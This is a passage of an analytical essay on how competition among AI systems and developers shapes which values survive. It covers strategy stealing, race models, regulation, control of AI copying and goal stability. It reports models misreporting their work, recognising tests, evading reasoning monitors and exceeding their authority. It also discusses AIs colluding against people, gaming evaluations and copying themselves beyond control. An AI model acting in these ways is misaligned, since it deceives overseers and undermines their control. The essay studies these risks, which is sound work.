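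If competition among patient agents preserves whatever aims they began with, it preserves bad ones too. Caring about the distant future isn't the same as caring about other people. A king who wants his dynasty to rule forever is as patient as any altruist, and so is an AI that wants as many copies of itself as possible. Christiano acknowledged that his impression of people's long-term values came mostly from academics and intellectuals, and an AI population needn't start with the human mixture of values.

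### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano later restated the idea using a term from game theory, "strategy stealing". In some board games, an extra piece never hurts its owner. The second player in such a game can't have a guaranteed way to win. If such a strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and follow the strategy. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

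*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies the strategy-stealing argument to AI. Suppose AIs with aims nobody intended control 1 percent of the world's resources, and people with trustworthy AIs control the other 99 percent. Those people could form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AIs. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the unaligned AIs, each should end up with about as much, and people should keep about 99 percent of the influence over the future. Christiano assumes that a similar-sized group of humans can match any strategy the AIs use. The assumption covers only *flexible influence*, meaning resources and power that people can use for whatever they later decide they want.

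The researcher Wei Dai objected in the comments that people make mistakes an ideal strategist wouldn't. Many alignment proposals aim for *corrigible* AIs, which accept human correction. Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the mistaken ones, and will do worse than an AI that pursues a fixed goal with superhuman planning. People may also fail to copy a strategy because they can't understand it.

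Christiano answered that a user could ask for something like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it", and leave the means to the AI. He planned to train such an AI with help from an even smarter one, so that it would know as much as any unaligned rival about which resources were worth having. The assumption therefore depends on his alignment methods working without making the trustworthy AIs noticeably less capable.

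Dai also worried that people might care less about the distant future than they would after careful thought. If so, unaligned AIs would gain a one-time advantage, and people could still lose much of the future's potential value as a result. Christiano shared a version of this worry, fearing that people would hand resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

### What does it cost to have values?

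Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth and earn the same return, but one spends 1 percent of its wealth each year on what it values. It will have about half as much wealth as its rival after 69 years (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5) and about a tenth as much after 229 years. It could keep pace with its rival by postponing that spending.

Waiting also leaves more to spend. With a 5 percent return, the lineage that waits has 29 times its starting wealth after 69 years. The lineage that spends as it goes has spent 3.6 times its starting wealth by then and has 14.5 times left, about 18 times in total. But waiting only helps if the aim survives. If the patient lineage has a 1 percent chance each year of losing its original aim, the chance that it still has that aim after 69 years is one half. Its expected wealth available for the original aim is then 14.5 times its starting wealth, the same as the spending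 lineage has left.

A growth disadvantage matters if its annual rate multiplied by the length of the contest is large. A lineage that grows 0.01 percentage points a year slower than its rivals loses less than 1 percent of its relative size in 69 years, but would lose nearly two thirds in ten thousand years.

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run effects of AI, has argued that keeping its values would put a civilisation at almost no disadvantage in settling space. He imagines two civilisations sending out probes that build more probes wherever they land. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, and the Locusts only want to expand. The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the last galaxies within range, and only then start creating those happy lives.

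Any such probe must carry a huge store of data for navigation and manufacturing. Instructions to create good lives at the end might enlarge that store by one part in a billion. Shulman suggests that, because data is a small part of the probe's mass, the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall about a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts, far less than the delay from one unlucky collision.

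The argument works only if the race ends. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so only a limited region can be settled. In an endless universe, even an advantage of one trillionth would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians. The argument also works only if settlers can hold what they have taken. If every star system had to devote all its resources to defence forever, nobody would ever get to build good lives.

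Hanson largely agreed in a comment. He added that the patient side must hold a good part of the frontier at the start, compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use its resources for other purposes only where it has fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the competition. That takes great foresight and self-control, though it is probably easier to design a probe with self-control than to find a person who has it.

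A sales agent is in a much worse position than a probe between galaxies, which has nobody to mislead. Candour's value affects every sale and reduces Candour's relative size by about 15 percent with each release.

### Markets that select for patience

Economists first asked a similar question about firms. In 1950 Armen Alchian argued that markets keep the firms that make a profit, whether through planning or luck. In 1953 Milton Friedman used a similar idea to defend the assumption that firms behave as if they maximise profit, since firms that did otherwise would tend not to last. Applied to investors, this idea became the *market selection hypothesis*, which holds that people who predict badly lose their money to people who predict well.

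Alvaro Sandroni published conditions under which this is true in 2000, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley extended the analysis in 2006. They studied *complete markets*, in which traders can buy and sell claims on every possible future event in advance. In the simplest case, where the same kind of random event happens independently in each period, a trader's fate depends on a *survival index*:

*s* = log *β* − *D*

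Here *β* is the trader's discount factor, a measure of patience. A trader with *β* = 0.97 values consumption next year at 97 percent of the same consumption now. *D* measures how wrong the trader's beliefs are. If an event has probability *p* and the trader believes it is *q*, then *D* is *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). This has the same form as Lo and Zhao's growth regret, and it is zero when the belief is correct. If a trader's index is lower than someone else's, that trader's share of consumption shrinks towards zero.

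The reason is that traders in a complete market keep dealing until no further swap would benefit both sides. As a result, the ratio between any two traders stays constant for the product of three factors: *β* raised to the number of periods elapsed, the probability the trader gave to everything that has happened, and the benefit the trader would get from a little more consumption. If differences in patience and accuracy make the product of the first two factors shrink faster for one trader, that trader's benefit from extra consumption must grow without limit relative to the other's. When total output stays within fixed bounds, this can happen only if that trader's consumption falls towards zero.

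Suppose the event is a fair coin toss:

| Trader | Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.96 | 50% | −0.041 |
| Ben | 0.97 | 55% | −0.035 |
| Cleo | 0.97 | 60% | −0.051 |

Ben outlasts Ann because his extra patience makes up for a slightly wrong belief. Cleo is as patient as Ben, but her belief is so wrong that Ann outlasts her. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to a trader who has twice as many, Cleo's consumption relative to Ann's typically halves only about every 69 years.

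The index doesn't include what the traders buy. Ben would do equally well whether he spent his money on yachts or mosquito nets. This supports Christiano's claim that competition can select for patience without selecting for any particular purpose.

In *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences*, Hanson (2003) quoted the abstract of Blume and Easley's paper and suggested that if selection shapes our descendants' beliefs and preferences, they will update their beliefs by the rules of probability and won't discount future consumption at all. That forecast goes further than the theorem, which only compares the traders who are present, so a trader with a discount factor of 0.97 can win if nobody has a higher one.

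According to the abstract that Hanson quoted, the result may fail in incomplete markets, where survival can depend on how much traders benefit from different levels of consumption. Markets for AI are very incomplete. A line of sales agents can't sell shares in its 2060 earnings to make up for income it loses today by being candid, and it can't buy insurance against its developer closing down.

Some of the theorem's other assumptions are also a poor fit. In an economy that keeps growing, a trader who soon has enough saves less than one who always wants more, even if both are equally patient. Competition would then favour values that always call for more resources over modest ones, such as wanting a comfortable life for everyone now alive. The theorem also assumes that traders never steal from one another and that their preferences never drift, though AI researchers are still trying to achieve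 that kind of goal preservation.

### Where are the patient people?

If competition reliably rewards patience, billions of years of evolution should have produced more of it. *Evolution of time preference by natural selection* (1994), by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, offers an explanation. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so a resource that reaches the child a generation from now is worth about half as much to the parent, in evolutionary terms, as the same resource today. Rogers calculated that people shaped by this pressure would produce a long-term interest rate of ln(2) per generation, or about 2 percent a year. An AI's exact copies would be identical to it, so it would not have this reason to discount the future.

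Hanson took up the puzzle in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*. Investment returns have long exceeded economic growth. A fund that earned 5 percent a year in an economy growing at 3 percent, and never spent anything, would double its share of the economy every 36 years. After twenty doublings, or about 720 years, its share would grow from a millionth of the economy to nearly all of it, although its returns would surely fall before then. No church, family or nation has come close, so either nobody is that patient or something stops those who are.

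Hanson considered whether genes might still control how much cultures value the future, or whether people might be so bad at long-term planning that cultures learned not to rely on it. About 8 percent of the world's output goes to projects that cost more than a billion dollars each, and these usually run late, go over budget and lose money overall. He leaned towards a mixture of both explanations, in which cultures have found only a few reliable ways to invest in the distant future. For example, religions recruit the young, an investment that is harder for managers to steal than money.

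One reader replied that ageing explains most human impatience, because people don't save much for a future self who will be old. That may well be right, and it also suggests that AIs would be more patient than humans, since software doesn't age. A lineage of AIs that could trust its copies to manage its savings would have overcome most of the obstacles on Hanson's list, and would be unlikely to share the near-term concerns of the people who built it.

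### Values that cannot wait

Bostrom warned of this kind of loss in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He described agents who care about flourishing, and so spend some of their resources on things like play and friendship, and others who do only what increases their fitness. If the first kind must compete with the second, they may dwindle until a rich and technologically advanced civilisation has nobody left who enjoys anything.

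Shulman's Eudaimonians avoid this fate by postponing everything they care about until competition is over. Many human values can't be postponed. Someone who wants her friends to be happy can't wait until the last galaxy is settled, and a plan to relieve the suffering of people alive today is useless if it starts in a million years. If the growth stage lasts much longer than the stage that follows, what happens to minds during growth may also matter more than the good lives at the end.

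Some of these values cost less to keep than one might expect. Suppose a lineage looks after the people now alive, and that this costs a fixed sum each year, equal to 1 percent of the lineage's starting wealth. With a 5 percent return, the lineage can fund this forever by setting aside 21 percent of its starting wealth. It therefore stays at 79 percent of the size of a rival that spends nothing, however long the contest lasts. But the lineage falls further and further behind if what it gives up grows with its size, as it would if every copy of an AI spent 1 percent of its time on play. Bostrom's worry is most serious in this case, because the total time spent on play grows with the population.

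Values that forbid a winning tactic are most at risk from competition. The patient Candour at the beginning of this section keeps its long-term aim by misleading shoppers today. An agent with a rule against misleading anybody can't do that, however patient it is, and strategy stealing fails because the agent refuses to copy the winning strategy. So if dishonesty gives an advantage, competition among far-sighted agents will favour those that treat honesty as a means over those that treat it as a rule. The people who most want trustworthy AI probably have in mind agents that treat honesty as a rule.

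Caring about others also gives rivals something to threaten. An AI that wants people to be safe may give up resources to stop someone from harming them, while an AI that only wants copies of itself can't be pressured in that way. Threats may even give an agent a reason to abandon its goal. In one thought experiment, an AI that wants paperclips faces blackmail while it is still weak. It rewrites its goal so that giving in would be unbearable, and makes sure the blackmailers can see that the change is real. They leave it alone and it grows powerful, but it no longer wants exactly what it wanted before. This is an exception to the drive Omohundro describes for agents to protect their goals, because giving up the old goal was the best way to serve it at the time.

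People can make dishonesty or threats unprofitable through law, inspection or an agreement to slow down. An honest agent then doesn't need these tactics to compete.

### Ending the contest

Agents that want different things could also stop competing by merging their goals. Suppose one lineage controls 60 units of resources and another controls 40. If they fight, the first has a 60 percent chance of taking everything, but the fighting destroys a fifth of the total, so they can expect 48 and 32 units. Both do better if they build a joint successor that spends 60 units on the first lineage's goal and 40 on the second's. If one lineage is more patient than the other, both could gain still more by having the successor spend mostly on the impatient lineage's goal early and mostly on the patient one's later.

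Each side must know how strong the other is and trust the successor to keep the bargain. This may be easier for AIs that can inspect one another's code, which is why Yudkowsky feared that they would cooperate against humans. Human values would be at a disadvantage in such a bargain because nobody knows how to write them down in a form another party could check.

A merger also protects a losing value less than it might seem to. Ten releases into the sales contest, Candour has about 16 percent of the copies, but Closer has little reason to give Candour's aims 16 percent of the weight, because Candour will be down to 3 percent if Closer waits another ten releases. Candour can get a good bargain only if continued competition would also hurt Closer, for instance through price wars or the risk of new laws. Its position is strongest at the start, before its slower growth has reduced its share, and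 would be stronger still if nobody yet knew which agent would grow faster.

Competition could also end if someone gains lasting control. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AI that can do whatever human minds can would make it possible to preserve a set of values, and an institution that competently pursues them, for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They call this *lock-in*.

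Finnveden and colleagues say earlier regimes failed to last because foreign powers intervened, rulers aged and died, or changes in technology or society favoured new values. AI could remove some of these causes. Writing preserves a lawgiver's words, but later readers can't ask what the lawgiver meant. They point out that advanced AI would let people preserve whole minds. An institution could store many identical copies of a mind that understood its founding purpose, use the copies to correct one another's errors, and consult one whenever a new situation made the purpose unclear.

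A sceptic might reply that human values are spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, rather than stored separately from everything else people know, and that new experiences can shift them. If AI minds are similar, an AI that learns enough to run a changing world may end up with changed values. Stored copies help, because a copy without the new experiences can judge whether the working version still serves the original purpose. But as the world changes, the copy would know less and less about the situations it has to judge.

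An institution with faster-growing rivals would still be in Candour's position, so Finnveden and colleagues consider one that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and that is strong enough to defend itself against outsiders.

Lock-in works for many kinds of values, so it would preserve a cruel or mistaken purpose as faithfully as a good one. If it came late in a contest like the one between Candour and Closer, it would mostly preserve whatever had already won. But an institution could permanently enforce only a few rules, such as a ban on taking resources by force, and leave people and AIs free to disagree and change their minds about everything else. Lineages would still grow at different rates under those rules, but the slower ones would at least keep what they had.

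## Can developers and governments resist competitive pressure?

No institution can yet set rules for everyone who builds AI. For now, the companies that build AI and the governments that regulate them influence which values competition rewards, but they also compete with one another. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection fit companies about as well as they fit software. Some companies are more careful than others, their staff and written policies preserve that care from year to year, and customers and investors let some grow faster than others. *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the gradual transfer of control to AI, argues that governance must therefore address the behaviour of companies and states as well as AI systems.

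Competition could remove caution from the industry in two ways. Cautious companies could shrink relative to the others, or they could keep up by becoming less cautious. In the Price equation, the shrinking would be selection and the change of policy would be transmission.

### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI, each adjusting its caution to its rivals. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

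Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the *enmity* between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins. With *n* equal teams, that costs it *ε*/*n*. Safety settles where the gain equals the loss, at

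*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams increase the danger because each team expects to lose anyway, so its own recklessness seldom costs it anything, while the advantage of going slightly faster stays the same. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take full precautions. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which makes a disaster 60 percent likely. If the five teams were half as hostile, the risk would fall to 20 percent.

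Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team always wins, but only by being reckless enough to deter the runner-up. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. The table applies the formulas to full enmity:

| What each team knows | *µ* = 2, two teams | *µ* = 2, five teams | *µ* = 10, two teams | *µ* = 10, five teams |
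|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When *µ* is 10, skill matters much more than cutting corners, so the risk is lower. At this value, extra teams even make the race safer if teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

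In the model, the winner takes the only prize. In the AI industry so far, know-how has leaked and companies a few months behind have still earned a great deal. This makes losing less painful, which lowers *e*. But the industry also resembles the most dangerous row of the table, because companies publish benchmark scores with each release and everyone can see how close the race is.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. Merging also reduces the number of teams.

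### When does caution spread?

Real companies copy what works rather than calculating an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulated 100 teams that race in pairs and tend to imitate the more successful ones. Safe teams pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe teams skip them and move at a higher speed *v*, but have a probability *p* of losing all their earnings in a disaster.

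In a short race, only the final prize matters. Two safe teams get half of it each. Two unsafe teams also share it, but they finish *v* times as fast and keep their earnings with probability 1 − *p*, so each earns (1 − *p*)*v*/2 per unit of time. Everyone is therefore better off being safe if

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

But an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Safe conduct spreads only if it earns more across both kinds of opponent, which means that ½ + 0 must be greater than (1 − *p*)*v* + (1 − *p*)*v*/2. This gives

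*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

If unsafe teams are 50 percent faster, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, in what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, unsafe conduct takes over even though all the teams would do better if everyone were safe. Adding teams widens the zone because a larger group is more likely to include at least one reckless team.

They conclude that when the risk of disaster is below 33 percent, regulation would do harm because society gains from speed. But they count only the racers' earnings, and even in the version where disasters spread, the damage falls on other racers. If disasters also hurt bystanders, the lower threshold falls, because caution becomes worthwhile at smaller risks. The upper threshold stays the same, because harm to bystanders doesn't affect which teams others imitate. For AI, the dilemma zone between the two thresholds is therefore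 probably wider than the model suggests.

In long races, the income from each round matters more than the final prize, and cautious teams can do better. With a disaster risk of 60 percent, unsafe teams dominated the short races, while the long races were dominated by safe teams and by conditional teams, which start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. Adding conditional teams doesn't change the thresholds in short races.

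Inspection also works better in long races. An unsafe team loses a round's income each time it gets caught, but it can still win the prize. Inspectors who can only embarrass a company or reduce its sales would therefore make little difference in a short race. They would need the power to take away the prize, for instance by blocking a release.

The teams in this model differ only in strategy. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) extends the analysis to networks in which some competitors have much more influence than others. These networks are closer to an industry where a few companies set the pace.

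### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic, which makes Claude, promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

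This is close to what the leading team does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the size of the lead determines how cautious the team can be without losing it. Anthropic has a reasonable case for not stopping alone, since less cautious companies would build the same systems slightly later and Anthropic would have less influence over how they did it. But every company near the frontier can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

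The condition is also hard to meet. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it said the model beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic was then days from its stock market debut, which would give it shareholders with their own views about pauses. Competition changed Anthropic's policy without Anthropic having to lose customers, so a study that tracked only market shares would have missed the change.

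### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's recent decisions suggest that developers can sometimes resist competitive pressure. In late September it abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found problems with safety and alignment, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg reports that the company also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

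So a company in a fierce race can withhold a finished model. But the faults would also have worried paying customers, who don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and gives a poor account of what it did. Companies can lose business to competitors over this sort of danger, as airlines can over poor safety, so OpenAI's decision is weak evidence that it would make a sacrifice its customers didn't value.

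OpenAI's restrictions on cyber security are better evidence that developers can resist competitive pressure. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened GPT-6.2's default limits on risky requests and admitted that the model was less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. The limits disadvantage some customers, and many of the people they protect aren't customers. OpenAI also cut Astra's price for developers by 20 percent, which may have partly compensated customers.

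The delay lasted less than two months, and the replacement wasn't clearly safer than the model already on sale. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of its reports. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Because these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, they don't show how much OpenAI improved on the version it withheld.

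A single delay also sets a developer back much less than permanent restraint does. If Closer's makers skipped one release, they would have 77 percent as many copies as they would otherwise have had (1/1.3), and that share would not fall further, while Candour falls further behind with every release. OpenAI has shown that it can accept a one-time setback. It is still unknown whether any company can sustain restraint for years.

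### From a call to slow down to an accord

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, endorsed Amodei's call.

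Altman's promise resembles the conditional strategy in Han and colleagues' model, which works if the race is long and each side can see what the other is doing. Evaluators inside the laboratories would help with the second condition. But the people running these companies seem to believe the race is short, and such promises help least in a short race.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but the White House was considering giving it legal force (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

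The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when US administration officials met the signatories, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring whether its models access systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

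None of these steps limits how fast anyone develops AI or commits anyone to a pause, so the accord doesn't restore what Anthropic gave up in February. The companies also choose their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the question is a good one. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, so competition for business may favor lenient auditors.

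Governments also compete with each other. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump has said the US cannot let China take the lead. Hendrycks describes how far this reasoning could go in a war. Commanders may accept a 10 percent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they expect certain defeat without them, and commanders on the other side may do the same.

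### Designing better motives

Hendrycks proposes several defences and expects each to have weaknesses. Some change the agents themselves. An AI could consult a simulated "moral parliament", in which delegates for different ethical theories bargain and vote, so that no single theory can dominate. It could also have an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks harmful actions whether or not anyone is watching.

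These measures change which values enter the population but not how fast systems with those values grow. If a conscience blocks profitable actions, its owner has a reason to remove it, and people who download an open-weight model can try to remove it themselves. Honesty checks can also fail under competition because, as Hendrycks points out, an AI that sincerely believed a flattering account of its own plans would pass one.

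Good motives need protection from rivals that lack them. Without that protection, good motives, like accurate copying, only give people more time to change what the market rewards.

### Common rules

Regulation can directly change what the market rewards. If Closer's only advantage were that it doesn't mention cheaper items, a law requiring every sales agent to mention them would make Closer and Candour grow at the same rate, and Candour would keep its half of the market. A burden that slows every lineage equally drops out of the selection term, just as a benefit shared by every lineage does. Candour's makers could therefore rationally lobby for a rule that restricts them as well, and Amodei's call for coordination makes sense for the same reason.

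Hendrycks's model for AI regulation is the US aviation authority, which approves aircraft before they enter service. Deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 percent in twenty years. But aviation rules came after crashes, and he argues that AI rules can't wait for an equivalent disaster.

Rules also have to cover everyone who competes. The White House accord covers six American companies, so it doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose models anyone can download. A burden placed only on American companies still affects which models are selected, unless foreign competitors accept it too or American buyers can't switch to foreign models.

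Hendrycks also proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs that would band together against any AI that tried to seize power. This would give AIs less to gain from acting selfishly. But it works only if no single AI is stronger than all the others combined, and AIs that can cooperate against a rogue AI can also collude against people. To guard against collusion, Hendrycks would make the AIs depend on humans. He concedes that competition would push against this dependence, since AIs could work more efficiently without them.

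He also advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to influence which systems spread. Salib and Hanson, who would rely on law and property, lean toward granting rights sooner. The timing of rights probably matters most, because targeted rewards would have less effect on an AI that already had its own money and hardware.

### Controlling reproduction

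Müller and colleagues want people to keep control over the copying of AI systems. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes this control as centralised, "absolute and complete". Müller and colleagues don't object to evolution as a technique. *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), a press release from KVAB, the Flemish academy to which Steels belongs, calls it an interesting way to find solutions inside a well-fenced sandbox.

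They insist on complete control because partial control favours whatever escapes it. Suppose unauthorised copies double every week and authorities delete 60 percent of them each week. The population shrinks by a fifth per week, so 1,000 copies would be gone in about seven months. But if one variant is only half as likely to be caught, it grows by 40 percent a week. Imperfect control can therefore succeed if the copies are few and die out before such a variant appears. This is a reason to act early. It also makes the demand for complete control seem too strong, and nobody knows how to achieve complete control. Rana and Singh argue that regulators would first need measurable thresholds to tell which deployments require control at all.

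Even complete control over an AI's reproduction would only ensure a breeder scenario, and the breeders would still be companies under competitive pressure. For example, shoppers would be no better off if a company approved every new copy of Closer by hand.

*Instrumental succession* takes almost the opposite position. It recommends letting AI improve itself with people in the loop, planning when to move them out of particular supervisory roles, and avoiding unnecessary technical blocks. This approach is more compatible with competition, but it relies on companies keeping people in the loop even when removing them would be cheaper.

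### Selecting by objective tests

Harris's advice to allocate computing power by automated criteria would change the standard by which AI systems are selected. It would help with agents like Closer if the criteria measured whether shoppers got what suited them.

Testing AI systems creates a difficulty, because selection then favours whatever passes the test. Hendrycks illustrates how an AI might behave with the case of Volkswagen, which fitted its cars with software that lowered their emissions during official tests but let them pollute on the road. GPT-6.2's greater ability to recognise tests suggests that fixed tests will become less informative as models improve.

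Changing the tests often would help, as it did in Eicher's simulations, and so would monitoring systems while they work. Infobae reports that OpenAI has built a central system, Control Room, which monitors its models' tasks and can stop them. But a test affects selection only if its result determines which systems grow. If a company is allowed to release a model that did badly on a test, the test only shows people what competition is selecting.

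### A single authority

A singleton could apply all these remedies at once, and no rival could gain by ignoring them. In the race models, a lone team has no reason to cut corners because it has no competitors.

Giving power to a single authority also removes the comparisons that reveal mistakes. Hendrycks notes that an AI built in the 1960s would have absorbed the prejudices of that decade, and a single authority could make today's prejudices permanent. A repressive government could use AI to watch its population and entrench its own values. People who live under several powers can at least see alternatives and sometimes move to them.

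Reaching a singleton by winning a race would be even more dangerous. If teams expect one side to end up in charge, a rival's victory looks close to a disaster. This is high enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and it encourages every team to drop its precautions. A government that announced it wanted to win such a race would give its rivals a reason to hurry. A treaty could create a much narrower authority, with power over a few dangerous activities such as releasing self-copying AI, and leave its members free to compete over everything else. States have already accepted such limits on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, though imperfectly, while remaining rivals.

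## Is one agent's goal stability the right thing to study?

Treaties, common rules and targeted rewards all act on a whole population of AI systems and their makers, while research on reflective stability studies a single agent and its own later versions. Much of this research began at MIRI, with Yudkowsky's picture of one fast-improving AI in the background. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares expect that self-improving agents may come to far surpass human intelligence. They want the first agent's reasoning about its future versions to be reliable even if those versions are much cleverer than it is. If one agent far outpaces all others, its future versions are the ones that matter, but if it has rivals, keeping its own goals may have little effect on which goals become common.

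### What the theorems promise

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) introduced tiling agents, whose goals repeat from each agent to its successor like tiles on a floor, and ran into an obstacle created by Löb's theorem.

Fallenstein and Soares call a further difficulty the Vingean principle. An agent can't vet a smarter successor by working out everything the successor will do, because an agent that could do so would already be as smart. It has to reason about the successor more abstractly. The explainer *Vingean reflection* uses the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player can't know in advance what it will think of, but it wouldn't bother if it expected the extra thoughts to aim at losing.

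Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real agents would rely entirely on formal proofs, though they thought proofs were the best available model of abstract reasoning. Stuart Armstrong had noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) followed up that observation with theorems about agents that maximize expected utility, meaning they choose whatever has the best average result by their own standards. In this paper, an agent *trusts* a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version, given the chance. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties is never motivated to change them.

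Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that picks a complete policy, a list of what to do in every situation it might face. Suppose one policy has the agent rewrite itself on Tuesday so that it acts differently on Wednesday, and another has it act that way on Wednesday without the rewrite. If results depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers the one with the rewrite.

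No real agent could settle everything it will ever do in one calculation, so Demski and colleagues also study an agent that chooses one action at a time, without knowing its other choices. Such an agent can get trapped in a worse set of choices than it could have made. Suppose it must press a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then must press again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, and it would do better if it could rewrite itself to choose both presses together. The theorem for this kind of agent has to rule out such traps by assumption.

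In a more realistic theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure. But the theorem covers only rewrites that change a single future decision, and it requires the agent to know how good that decision will be before knowing what it will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move is before you have found it. They call their results sketches and think the theory is far from giving practical advice.

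All these theorems also need a *fairness assumption*, since otherwise "the environment could simply punish tiling". An environment may fairly penalise an agent for walking east, because the agent could have walked somewhere else, but not for being written in a particular programming language.

A market is mostly fair in this sense. Shops buy Closer because of what it does in conversations with customers, and they would pay as much for a differently built agent that did the same. So if Candour's goal is to give each customer honest advice, the theorem could apply to it in full, and Candour would still lose nearly all its market share. In the mathematics, rivals are part of the environment that determines how well an agent achieves its goal, and the number of copies of each agent is not represented.

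Rivals and owners can also break the assumption by responding to an agent's internal workings. Developers who deleted every model that resisted retraining would be punishing tiling directly. So would the blackmailers who left the paperclip agent alone only after seeing that it had changed its goal.

### Stability against newcomers

Biologists have a notion of stability that does count copies. John Maynard Smith and George Price, who also devised the Price equation, introduced it in 1973 to explain why animals seldom fight to the death. Write *E*(*S*, *T*) for the payoff to strategy *S* when it meets strategy *T*. Then *S* is an *evolutionarily stable strategy* if, for every different strategy *T*, either

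*E*(*S*, *S*) > *E*(*T*, *S*)

or the two sides are equal and

*E*(*S*, *T*) > *E*(*T*, *T*)

A newcomer is rare at first and nearly always meets *S*, so it usually fails if it does worse against *S* than *S* does against itself. If the two do equally well against *S*, the outcome depends on the rare meetings with other newcomers.

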